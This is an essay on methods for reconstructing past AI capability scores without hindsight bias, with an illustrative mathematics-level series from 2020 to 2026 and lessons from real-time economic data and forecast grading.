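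Lucky guesses can also be mistaken for memory. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) asked models, for each of 100 quarters, whether American growth had been above 2%, again giving them only the date. It measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so pure guessing gives 0.5. A model whose training text stopped in 2011 still scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, apparently because its general expectations about dates happened to fit the period.

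Modern models should therefore be compared with a model that could not have learned the answers, and six of the seven that Arunkumar and colleagues tested still beat such a model. The correction is likely to be larger in AI, because a model with no training data about GPT-4 could still predict that it beat GPT-3, since newer models usually beat older ones.

### Separating the searcher from the scorer

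Having one person search and another score keeps the scorer from seeing rejected pages, but the searcher has hindsight too. Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who believed the British had won gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a 5.78, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those given no outcome. A searcher in 2026 may likewise choose the 2020 papers that later proved important and leave out the dead ends.

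The best protection against hindsight is to choose documents by a rule that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks is important, such as taking every paper at certain conferences that reports a mathematics result, though the scorer will still remember the later years.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting benchmark, shows how selection can reintroduce later knowledge. It replayed questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let models search an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, which returned only those written before each question's cutoff. All nine models predated the events, so they could not have learned the answers in training. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of them, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179.

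But although every document the models saw was free of later information, the researchers used the real outcomes to choose the questions. They kept only questions for which the archive strongly supported what actually happened, then selected further to balance topics and answers, leaving 216 of 3,427 settled questions. The result shows that searching helps when good evidence exists, but it probably overstates the benefit for a typical question, where the archive may support the wrong answer or contain nothing useful.

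### Hiding names and dates, and shuffling the order

A rater who doesn't know which system a file describes can't apply what they remember about it. Replacing "GPT-3" with "System A" and removing the dates may be enough to hide the system's identity from people outside the field, but an AI researcher would recognise GPT-3 from its 175 billion parameters alone.

Language models are even better at recognising anonymised text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from an excerpt that mentioned little more than retail sales, a large order and a change in tax law. It recognised the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

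Removing more detail from a capability file makes the system harder to recognize, but the numbers that often identify it are also evidence, and the file is useless without them. A reasonable compromise is to hide names, dates and parameter counts, keep the test results, and ask each rater to guess the system and the year after scoring. If raters who guess correctly give higher scores than those who don't, hindsight is a likely cause. If both groups give the same scores, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because a rater may have a sense of the period without being able to name the system.

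Someone also has to apply any rule that depends on the date before the date is hidden from raters. For example, the sample criterion for word problems allows only methods published by the as-of date, which raters can't check if they can't see that date.

Shuffling the files addresses a narrower problem, which is that a rater who scores 2018, 2019 and 2020 in sequence will expect each score to be at least as high as the last, and may produce a smooth rise that the evidence doesn't support. Random order removes that pressure, but some raters may still recognise the period. The models that sorted the presidents perfectly could probably put shuffled files back in order too.

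### Models trained only on old text

The only reliable way to keep later facts out of a model is to never train it on them. Researchers have built several families of models using only text from before a cutoff date. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Talkie, which Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) use in *Time Machine Experiments*, was trained only on English text published before 1930.

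These models are small. ChronoGPT has about 1.5 billion parameters, DatedGPT about 1.3 billion, and Talkie 13 billion. According to Gao and colleagues, such models are good at simple tasks but limited compared with the leading ones. The ChronoGPT version whose training data ends in 2019 is the natural choice for scoring GPT-3 as of June 2020, although it lacks data from the first half of that year. It has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and probably could not assess a file of research papers against a rubric.

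Ye and colleagues used an ordinary model that is older than the events, but this approach runs into the same difficulty. It works for events in 2025 because capable models from 2024 still exist. For June 2020, the rater would have to be a model like GPT-2, which METR found could complete only tasks that take people about two seconds. Models that predate the events are therefore least able to rate the oldest dates, where hindsight has had the most time to build up.

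Later knowledge can still slip into a model trained on dated text. Nearly everything published before 1930 survives on paper, so a computer has to read scanned pages. Talkie's makers avoided using modern AI programs for this because they can insert present-day facts into the transcription. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce later knowledge, through the people and programs involved. Yakura and colleagues therefore advise testing the finished system, not just the underlying model.

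The questions themselves can also contain hindsight. Arunkumar and colleagues compared their models with a simple program that counted phrases in central-bank statements. They note that the program had hindsight too, because its phrase lists came from people who knew how the bank's language later developed. A rubric written in 2026 has the same problem, even if the rater doesn't know what happened later.

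### How much agreement between raters proves

Most rating projects report how often two raters agree. The raw percentage can be misleading if nearly all the answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

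Li and colleagues had people check 36 of the pieces of reasoning that an AI judge had audited. The people and the AI agreed 94% of the time both on whether the reasoning was logically consistent and on whether it kept to the cutoff date. Kappa was 0.64 for consistency and 0.86 for the cutoff, which implies that chance alone would produce about 83% and 57% agreement. The chance figure is higher for consistency probably because almost all the reasoning was consistent, so 94% agreement is less impressive there. A capability series in which most early dates score Level 1 would have the same problem, and anyone publishing one should report kappa alongside raw agreement.

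A high kappa shows that raters understand the rubric in the same way, but not that they are free of hindsight, because two people who lived through the same six years may make the same mistake. It is more useful to compare raters who know different amounts about what came later, such as an AI researcher and a chemist scoring the same masked file. If the researcher consistently gives higher scores, the reason may be hindsight, or the researcher may just understand the evidence better.

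Fischhoff could measure the bias because one group of students did not know the outcome. Nobody can assemble such a group for GPT-3 in 2020, but raters today don't yet know what will follow the AI of December 2026. They could score today's frontier on a frozen rubric now and seal the scores with the evidence file. In 2028, new raters could score the same file, and the difference between the two sets of scores would be an estimate of hindsight bias for this task. The first scores have to be in writing because people can misremember their earlier judgments. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they were asked months later to recall their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened.

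## What does a full reconstruction look like, step by step?

To show how these rules work together, this section scores AI's mathematical ability at seven dates from June 2020 to November 2026. The scores are only an illustration, and nobody should cite them as measurements. The same author wrote the rubric, chose the evidence and gave the scores, all in December 2026, so the series lacks most of the safeguards against hindsight described above.

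### The rubric

The five levels are those of the first section, now with an evidence rule for each.

| Level | Problems | Threshold | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addition and subtraction with up to three digits | More than half of each | At least 200 random sums of each kind |
| 2 | Grade-school word problems with two to eight steps | More than half | At least 200 new problems in ordinary English |
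| 3 | High-school competition problems | More than half | At least 200 problems of mixed difficulty |
| 4 | Olympiad problems, with full proofs | More than half | One complete new olympiad paper, marked by experts |
| 5 | Problems open to mathematicians | More than half | A fair sample, with checked proofs and all failures counted |

At every level, the system has to read the problem as a person would see it and solve it without a calculator, a search tool or human help. It gives one final answer, though it may first write many drafts and choose between them itself. The series scores the public frontier, as defined in the first section. The score is the highest level AI has passed, provided it has also passed every level below.

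The rater enters a range if the best result clears a threshold by a margin small enough to be due to chance, or clears it but breaks one of the conditions. If no result clears a level's threshold, that level counts as not reached.

An International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) paper has only six problems, which is a small sample. A system that could solve half of all olympiad problems would solve at least five of the six about 11% of the time. A single paper is still enough for Level 4 because experts rarely mark 200 full proofs. The best-known result of 2025 also qualifies under this exception, and an author who already knew that result can't prove that it didn't influence the exception.

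### From sums to school competitions

The file for 30 June 2020 contains GPT-3's arithmetic results, which earned Level 1 in the first section. Subtraction now needs a separate pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 answered 94.2% of three-digit subtractions correctly, so the score is still 1.

In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published the first results on MATH, their benchmark of competition problems. The best result was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises. Models got at most 15% of the easiest problems right, and many of those resemble the opening questions of the AMC 8, an American contest for middle-school pupils. A system that fails such questions would probably also fail Level 2, so the score stays at 1.

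The next file, for 30 June 2022, has a much stronger result. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM language model trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva scored 78.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which is a pass at Level 2. On MATH it scored 33.6% with one solution per problem, and 50.3% when it wrote 64 solutions and gave the most common answer.

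The rubric allows this kind of voting, so the 50.3% counts. But with 5,000 problems on the MATH test, chance could move that figure by about 1.4 points either way, so we can't tell whether Minerva was really above 50%. Its rubric score is therefore 2–3. It would be 2 if the rubric allowed only one draft.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives GPT-4's score on GSM8K as 92.0%. OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set, though not the test questions, in the model's training data. That could have raised the score by a few points, but it can hardly explain a 42-point margin over the threshold.

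GPT-4 did poorly on two American high-school math contests, scoring 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10 and 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12. Each contest has 25 multiple-choice questions worth six points each, so GPT-4 got at most five right on the AMC 10, no better than guessing, and at most ten on the AMC 12. Fifty questions are too few to decide whether Level 3 was reached, and Minerva's 50.3% is still part of the evidence, so the score stays at 2–3.

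### From school competitions to olympiads

By 30 September 2024, AI had clearly passed Level 3. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which reports a score of 94.8% on MATH. On the 2024 AIME, a harder exam that American pupils take to qualify for the national olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

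These results also show how wide Level 3 is. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 60.3% on MATH but only about 10% on the AIME. Whether it passed the level would depend on which test the rater used.

Google had come close to Level 4 that July. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. They earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

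Four out of six is more than half, but people had translated the problems into a formal language the programs could read. This breaks the rule against human help, so the score for September 2024 is 3–4. The programs also took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The rubric has no time limit, so this doesn't affect the score.

A year later, AI met the conditions. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model read the 2025 problems in ordinary language and solved five of the six within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs and awarded 35 points, enough for gold. Google had added some general advice on olympiad problems to the model's instructions, which is ordinary prompting and not help with a particular problem.

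OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier (Willison, 2025). Both systems failed only on the sixth problem, so the two results are less independent than they look. The score for 31 July 2025 on the present-day scale is 4.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Level 5

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files of the proof and found no errors. The file for 30 November includes these checks, whereas a file for 20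 November would contain only the proof.

The score for 30 November 2026 is nevertheless 4. OpenAI's success rate of about 9% on open problems in October is far below the threshold for Level 5, and a single problem like the Riemann hypothesis is not a fair sample. The proof also breaks the rule against human help, because it took months of work guided by an expert, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

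This result shows that the threshold for Level 5 is badly chosen, since no human mathematician would reach it either. But lowering it now would fit the rubric to an already known result, so the change would have to wait for a second version. If that version accepted one famous problem and allowed expert guidance, November 2026 would score 5.

The scale also has no level between olympiad problems and open ones. Tier 4 of FrontierMath belongs there, because it consists of research problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro a score of 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. According to systems-analysis.ru, the revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so 98% probably means 40 of the 41 private ones. The five-level scale shows no advance between July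 2025 and November 2026, but an extra level for such problems would have shown a large one.

### The seven scores

| As-of date | Evidence file | Rule applied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2020 | GPT-3: 80.2% of three-digit additions, 94.2% of subtractions, 21.3% with two operations | Passes Level 1; fails Level 2 by inference | 1 |
| 31 March 2021 | Best model: 6.9% on MATH, at most 15% on its easiest problems | Fails Level 3; fails Level 2 by inference | 1 |
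| 30 June 2022 | Minerva: 78.5% on GSM8K, 50.3% on MATH | Passes Level 2; margin at Level 3 is within chance | 2–3 |
| 31 March 2023 | GPT-4: 92.0% on GSM8K, at most 10 of 25 on the AMC 12; Minerva's MATH result | Passes Level 2; Level 3 still undecided | 2–3 |
| 30 September 2024 | o1: 94.8% on MATH, 74% on the AIME; AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: four of six IMO problems | Passes Level 3; the Level 4 result involved human help | 3–4 |
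| 31 July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think: five of six IMO problems, officially marked | Passes Level 4 | 4 |
| 30 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved; about 9% success on open problems; 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Passes Level 4; fails Level 5 | 4 |

We can change one choice at a time to see how much these scores depend on it. The next table gives the hindsight scores, then the as-of scores after setting the threshold to 90%, after merging Levels 3 and 4, and after moving olympiad problems to second place in the order. The merged scale has only four levels.

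| Date | As-of | Hindsight | 90% threshold | Levels 3 and 4 merged | Olympiad second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| March 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| June 2022 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| March 2023 | 2–3 | 3 | 1–2 | 2 | 1 |
| September 2024 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3 | 3 | 1–4 |
| July 2025 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| November 2026 | 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 3 | 4 |

### With hindsight

With hindsight, only the score for March 2023 changes, from 2–3 to 3. At the end of May 2023, OpenAI researchers reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a model they had fine-tuned from GPT-4 solved about 70% of 500 MATH problems by majority vote. The result counts towards March because GPT-4 and the methods of fine-tuning and majority voting were already public then.

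For 2020, later studies give more detail but don't change the level. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), the largest GPT-3 model got only 2% of additions right with no worked examples, and up to 99.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that language models' accuracy at arithmetic closely follows how often the numbers appear in ordinary text. GPT-3 may therefore have scored below its 80.2% average on unusual sums, but that average is far enough above half to allow for this.

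The score for September 2024 remains a range. MathArena, an independent testing project, gave the 2025 IMO problems to three models newer than o1, and none scored above 38.1%. o1 therefore very likely could not have passed Level 4, but these results don't show how AlphaProof would have done without human translators.

The pass in July 2025 now looks better supported than it did at the time. GPT-5, released that August, later scored 69.3% on *MathNet*'s much larger set of olympiad problems, although some of those problems had been public for years.

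Allowing methods that people discovered later would matter more. The scores for June 2020 and March 2021 would both rise to 2, because GPT-3 eventually reached 55% on GSM8K with fine-tuning and a verifier.

Similarly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% on the 2025 IMO when MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best, but Huang and Yang (2025) got the same model to solve five of the six problems without any new training. Their method, described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, was to have the model write a solution, improve it, list the errors and correct them, and to accept a proof only after it had passed five checks in a row.

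MathArena then tested this procedure on a contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. The procedure therefore works on more than the six problems Huang and Yang reported.

If "public" meant open to ordinary customers, the July 2025 score would depend on whether this method counted. Huang and Yang first posted their paper that July, but the version dated 1 October also covers GPT-5, which wasn't released until August. To use the paper in the as-of file, a rater would have to find the July version.

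A gap this small between as-of and hindsight scores can be a sign of leakage. In June 2020 nobody had published a test of GPT-3 on several-step word problems, and a rater at the time might reasonably have entered 1–2. The rule counts a level as not reached if there is no passing result, which gives 1. Later tests confirmed that score, but the author already knew about them when writing the rule. Levels also hide smaller changes. Correcting the errors that Epoch AI found in Tier 4 of FrontierMath raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to about 63%. If the scale had a level for such problems, the model would fail it in an as-of score and pass it in a hindsight score.

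### With a stricter threshold

Raising the threshold to 90% lowers every score. GPT-3's 80.2% on addition no longer passes Level 1, so the scores for the first two dates drop to 0. Minerva's 78.5% on GSM8K no longer passes Level 2, but it supports Level 1, because a model that solves 78.5% of four-step problems must get about 94% of individual steps right.

GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K is now only two points above the threshold, and the practice problems in its training data could easily explain that margin, so March 2023 scores 1–2. The training data did not affect the score when the threshold was 50%.

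The olympiad gold medals no longer reach Level 4, since solving five of the six problems is 83%. The direct evidence for November 2026 is also too low, because the best model on *MathNet* in April scored 78.4%. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath, which has harder problems, suggests that AI had passed 90% by then, but FrontierMath doesn't require full proofs, so the score is 3–4.

A 90% threshold is very demanding by human standards. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a three-time IMO gold medallist, who got 18 right and would only just pass Level 3. The threshold is sensible for deciding whether people can rely on a system without checking its work, but poor for detecting early progress.

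### With two levels merged

Suppose Levels 3 and 4 are merged and tested on equal numbers of school competition and olympiad problems. Minerva would need 49.7% on the olympiad half to reach 50% overall, which is far beyond what it could do. The scores for 2022 and 2023 would therefore each be 2 instead of a range.

o1 scored 94.8% on the easier half, so it would need only a little over 5% on the olympiad problems to reach the merged level. No olympiad score for o1 was public in September 2024, but a model that could solve 74% of the AIME would very probably score that high. AI therefore reaches the merged level in September 2024 and stays there until November 2026, and the olympiad gold medals don't change its score.

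Changing the threshold altered all seven scores, merging two levels altered five, and using hindsight evidence altered one. In this series, at least, the scores depend more on the design of the rubric than on the choice between as-of and hindsight evidence.

### With the levels in another order

Someone who knew how events had gone also chose the order of the levels. AI passed arithmetic, word problems, school competitions and olympiads in that order, so a scale that lists them in the same order was bound to show a steady climb.

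An author in 2020 could have chosen the same order without hindsight. School curricula put arithmetic before word problems, and AI researchers expected AI to succeed at competitions before research. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives median forecasts from a 2016 survey of about 35 years for the Putnam, a contest for university students, and about 50 years for proving theorems.

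But an author who looked at what programs could already do might reasonably have placed olympiad problems, which ask for proofs, much lower, just above arithmetic and below word problems. In early 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues showed that existing proof and calculation tasks were considerably easier for models than competition problems written in words. Formal proofs follow strict rules that suit a computer, while word problems require understanding ordinary language.

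With that order, the score stays at 1 until March 2023, because AI hasn't passed the olympiad level and nothing above it counts. In September 2024 the score is 1–4, because AI is at Level 4 if AlphaProof's result counts and still at Level 1 if it doesn't. From July 2025 the score is 4. The same evidence that showed a steady climb now shows years without progress followed by a jump of three levels.

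Counting the levels passed, in any order, avoids this problem, and both orders then give the original as-of scores. But a count doesn't show which levels AI has passed. In December 2023, seven months before AlphaProof's silver medal, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its program FunSearch had made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. If one such discovery were enough for Level 5, AI would have reached Level 5 before Level 4. A list of the levels passed at each date would show that order.

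## How far can a forecaster rely on a reconstructed series?

A forecaster who extrapolates a series relies on its latest score and its growth rate. An error in a past score can distort either one, and a wrong growth rate usually does more harm.

### Level and slope

Kwa and colleagues use o1, whose 50% time horizon was 39 minutes, to show how an error in the time horizon affects a forecast differently from an error in the doubling time. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling and would reach the one-month horizon 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, AI would reach it 4.8 years later.

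An error in the doubling time matters less, relative to an error in the current horizon, as the target gets closer. Recent models have horizons of about 40 hours, so a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. Halving the 40 hours would delay reaching that target half as much as doubling the doubling time would.

An error in one score changes the estimated growth rate unless the other scores are off by the same factor. Suppose a horizon really grew from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes in five years, which is ten doublings at six months each. A forecaster wants to know when it will have doubled eight more times. The table shows what happens if one or both scores are four times too low.

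| Scores that are too low | Estimated doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months | 48 months |
| First only | 5 months | 40 months |
| Last only | 7.5 months | 75 months |
| Both | 6 months | 60 months |

If the first score is given as 15 seconds when it should be 1 minute, the series seems to contain twelve doublings when only ten happened. If both the first and last scores are too low by the same factor, the growth rate is right and only the starting point of the forecast is wrong. If only the last score is wrong, both the growth rate and the starting point are wrong.

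The same mistake in the first score distorts a short series more. With four real doublings in two years, it would cut the estimated doubling time from 6 months to 4.

Kwa and colleagues trust their trend more than any single horizon because many of their errors affect all models alike. If they happened to choose unusually hard tasks, every horizon would be too short. The horizons could also depend heavily on who was timed. On some fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If timing the staff had shortened every horizon by the same factor in that range, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would be 1.4 to 2.5 years later, but the doubling time would stay the same.

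Their study also contains an error that did change over time. The researchers calculated a second set of horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using other people's estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer. They counted each fix in the "under 15 minutes" group as 3.9 minutes, but when they timed people on four of these fixes, the average was 32.9 minutes. Weaker models solve mostly easy tasks, so the low estimates shortened those models' horizons most.

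From Claude 3 Opus to o1, both released in 2024, the time horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Across that year's models, it doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a smaller case, a regularisation mistake that lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. METR's correction in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That hardly matters in a series with many doublings.

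However, other reasonable choices also lower recent models' horizons. Fitting different curves lowers them by up to 35%, and leaving out the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about 7. Older models' horizons generally change less, so these choices also affect the growth rate. METR still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

### What economists saw at the time

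The best evidence that vintages matter comes from economics. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule for setting the main American interest rate:

rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor's rule recommends an interest rate based on inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage by which a country's output is above or below its trend. From 1987 to 1992, the rule matched the US Federal Reserve's decisions surprisingly well. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated its recommendations from the estimates that Federal Reserve staff had at each date. These differed from the recommendations based on 1994 data by up to nearly two percentage points, and they predicted the actual rate less well than assuming that it would not change.

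The revised data also made the actual rate in 1992 appear lower than the rule recommended, and some observers explained this by arguing that the bank had been helping the economy through financial difficulties. On the data available in 1992, the actual rate was higher than the rule recommended, because the recovery looked much weaker then than it did after revisions. Orphanides (2001), the published version of the study, concludes that revised data give "misleading descriptions of historical policy".

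The output gap is especially hard to estimate in real time. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001; journal version 2002), Orphanides and van Norden tried eight methods on American data for 1966 to 1997. For six of them, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. Depending on the method, the first estimate had the opposite sign from the final one 22% to 49% of the time. At 49%, the first estimate was about as reliable as a coin toss for telling whether the economy was above or below its trend.

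Corrections to the published output figures caused only a small part of these revisions. To separate the causes, the researchers calculated a third series, which estimated each quarter's gap using only the final data up to that quarter. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a popular method, the typical revision was 1.83 percentage points. Corrected data accounted for 0.66 points and the addition of later quarters for 1.60. (These are root mean squares, so the two parts don't sum to the total.) A trend is hard to estimate at the end of a series because only the following years show whether a weak quarter was a brief dip or the start of slower growth.

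Stitched capability scores for past dates can also change when later results are added. To measure this, a forecaster can refit the scale for each date, using only the results published by then, with today's corrections. If these scores differ greatly from the current ones, better records of the old tests will not solve the problem, because the refit already uses corrected results.

Revised data can make a forecasting method look better than it is. Orphanides and van Norden (2004), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, found that many revised output gaps seemed quite useful for predicting inflation, but forecasts from the real-time versions did not do nearly as well. A backtest on a reconstructed capability series may overstate a method's accuracy in the same way.

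Revisions can be large even after many years, so waiting for the final data doesn't settle the matter. An earlier study found that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates of the output gap had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. According to *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, the improvement is much smaller if the final estimates include revisions made in response to the global financial crisis.

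### Which data to judge a forecaster by

Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, found that Taylor's rule, applied to the data published at the time, would have led to much the same policy as the American central bank followed in the 1970s. This weakens the charge that the bank caused the decade's high inflation by ignoring a sensible rule and should have known better, though it doesn't make the policy a success.

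A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-5's time horizon in December 2025 had only METR's original estimate, so it would be unfair to mark them down for starting from the wrong number.

Revised data are the right choice for finding out what happened and for making a new forecast. They are also usually best for deciding whether a prediction about capability came true. But if the prediction was about a published number, such as METR's first estimate for a certain model, the judge should use that number even if METR later corrected it.

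### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding during 2027 and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people, later that year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A note from July 2026 puts the figure at about 75%, based on more data.

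At 65% of the predicted pace, the events of 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75%, counting from April 2025, gives August 2027 to December 2028. The revised grade therefore moves the end of the scenario forward by about seven months. (Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than simple scaling gives, because they thought growth in computing power would slow.)

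The grade also depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, so the results are averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75% even in February.

Some of the individual grades depend on past scores that later changed or turned out to be unreliable. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Because some of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, the highest achievable score is about 84%, so the prediction may have been out of reach for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. The flaws can't explain the whole miss, since the best model was still almost ten points below that limit.

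The scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was also too high, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new figures for the end of 2025 are similar to their original ones for the start of the scenario. With a lower starting point, AI would look behind schedule even if it had since improved as fast as they predicted.

A mistake in the forecast can matter as much as one in the data. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's timing, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

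Revised scores also affected the group's next forecast. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's revised series, and had reduced the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. At the new rate, the reduced horizon brings the date forward by about six months.

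By November, the speed-up of AI research due to AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). That conclusion relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

Even when the *AI 2027* forecast appeared too fast, it may have been closer than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less.

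### Sudden jumps and missing records

Some forecasters use reconstructed series to estimate how often technologies advance in sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts did this to judge how likely a jump is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including building heights and the speed of transatlantic messages.

It measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

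Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that the researchers judged to be clear breaks from a well-established trend.

These figures probably exaggerate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies likely to have them. About 32% of its trends had a clear break in which the technology jumped ahead by at least a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

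Missing records can make a series show jumps that never happened. In AI Impacts' data on machines for cleaning cotton, two inventions, one from 1747 and one from 1788, each appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend. The group thinks earlier machines it doesn't know about could easily explain both.

One lost record can make an advance look much larger than it was. Suppose the best known machine cleaned 100 pounds of cotton a day in 1700 and 110 in 1740, and a new one cleaned 400 in 1747. At the earlier rate of a quarter of a pound a year, the 1747 machine is 1,153 years ahead of the trend. If a forgotten machine had already cleaned 350 pounds in 1740, the earlier rate would be 6.25 pounds a year, and the 1747 machine would be one year ahead.

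AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out some safeguards. The researchers don't count a jump if there are fewer than two earlier records, and they usually don't count one if they think earlier records are missing. If they know only that an advance happened between 2010 and 2015, for example, they date it 2015. They choose the trend at each point from the earlier records alone, much as an observer at the time would have done, although they use sources found today.

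The choice of curve can matter as much as the records. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 had eleven jumps of between ten and 100 years of progress when measured against the group's usual straight-line or exponential trends, but none when measured against a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper faster than an exponential one.

Early AI results are sparse too, so the first published test of an ability may look like a jump. A forecaster who sees a jump should estimate how good an unrecorded earlier system would have to be to make the jump disappear, and how likely it is that such a system existed.

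### Checks on a finished series

Where scores from the time exist, the reconstructed series should usually rank systems in the same order, even though the numbers themselves can't be compared. If people at the time clearly preferred System B to System A but the series puts A ahead, the forecaster should find out why. The error isn't always in the series, since people may have relied on a faulty test or a claim that was later withdrawn.

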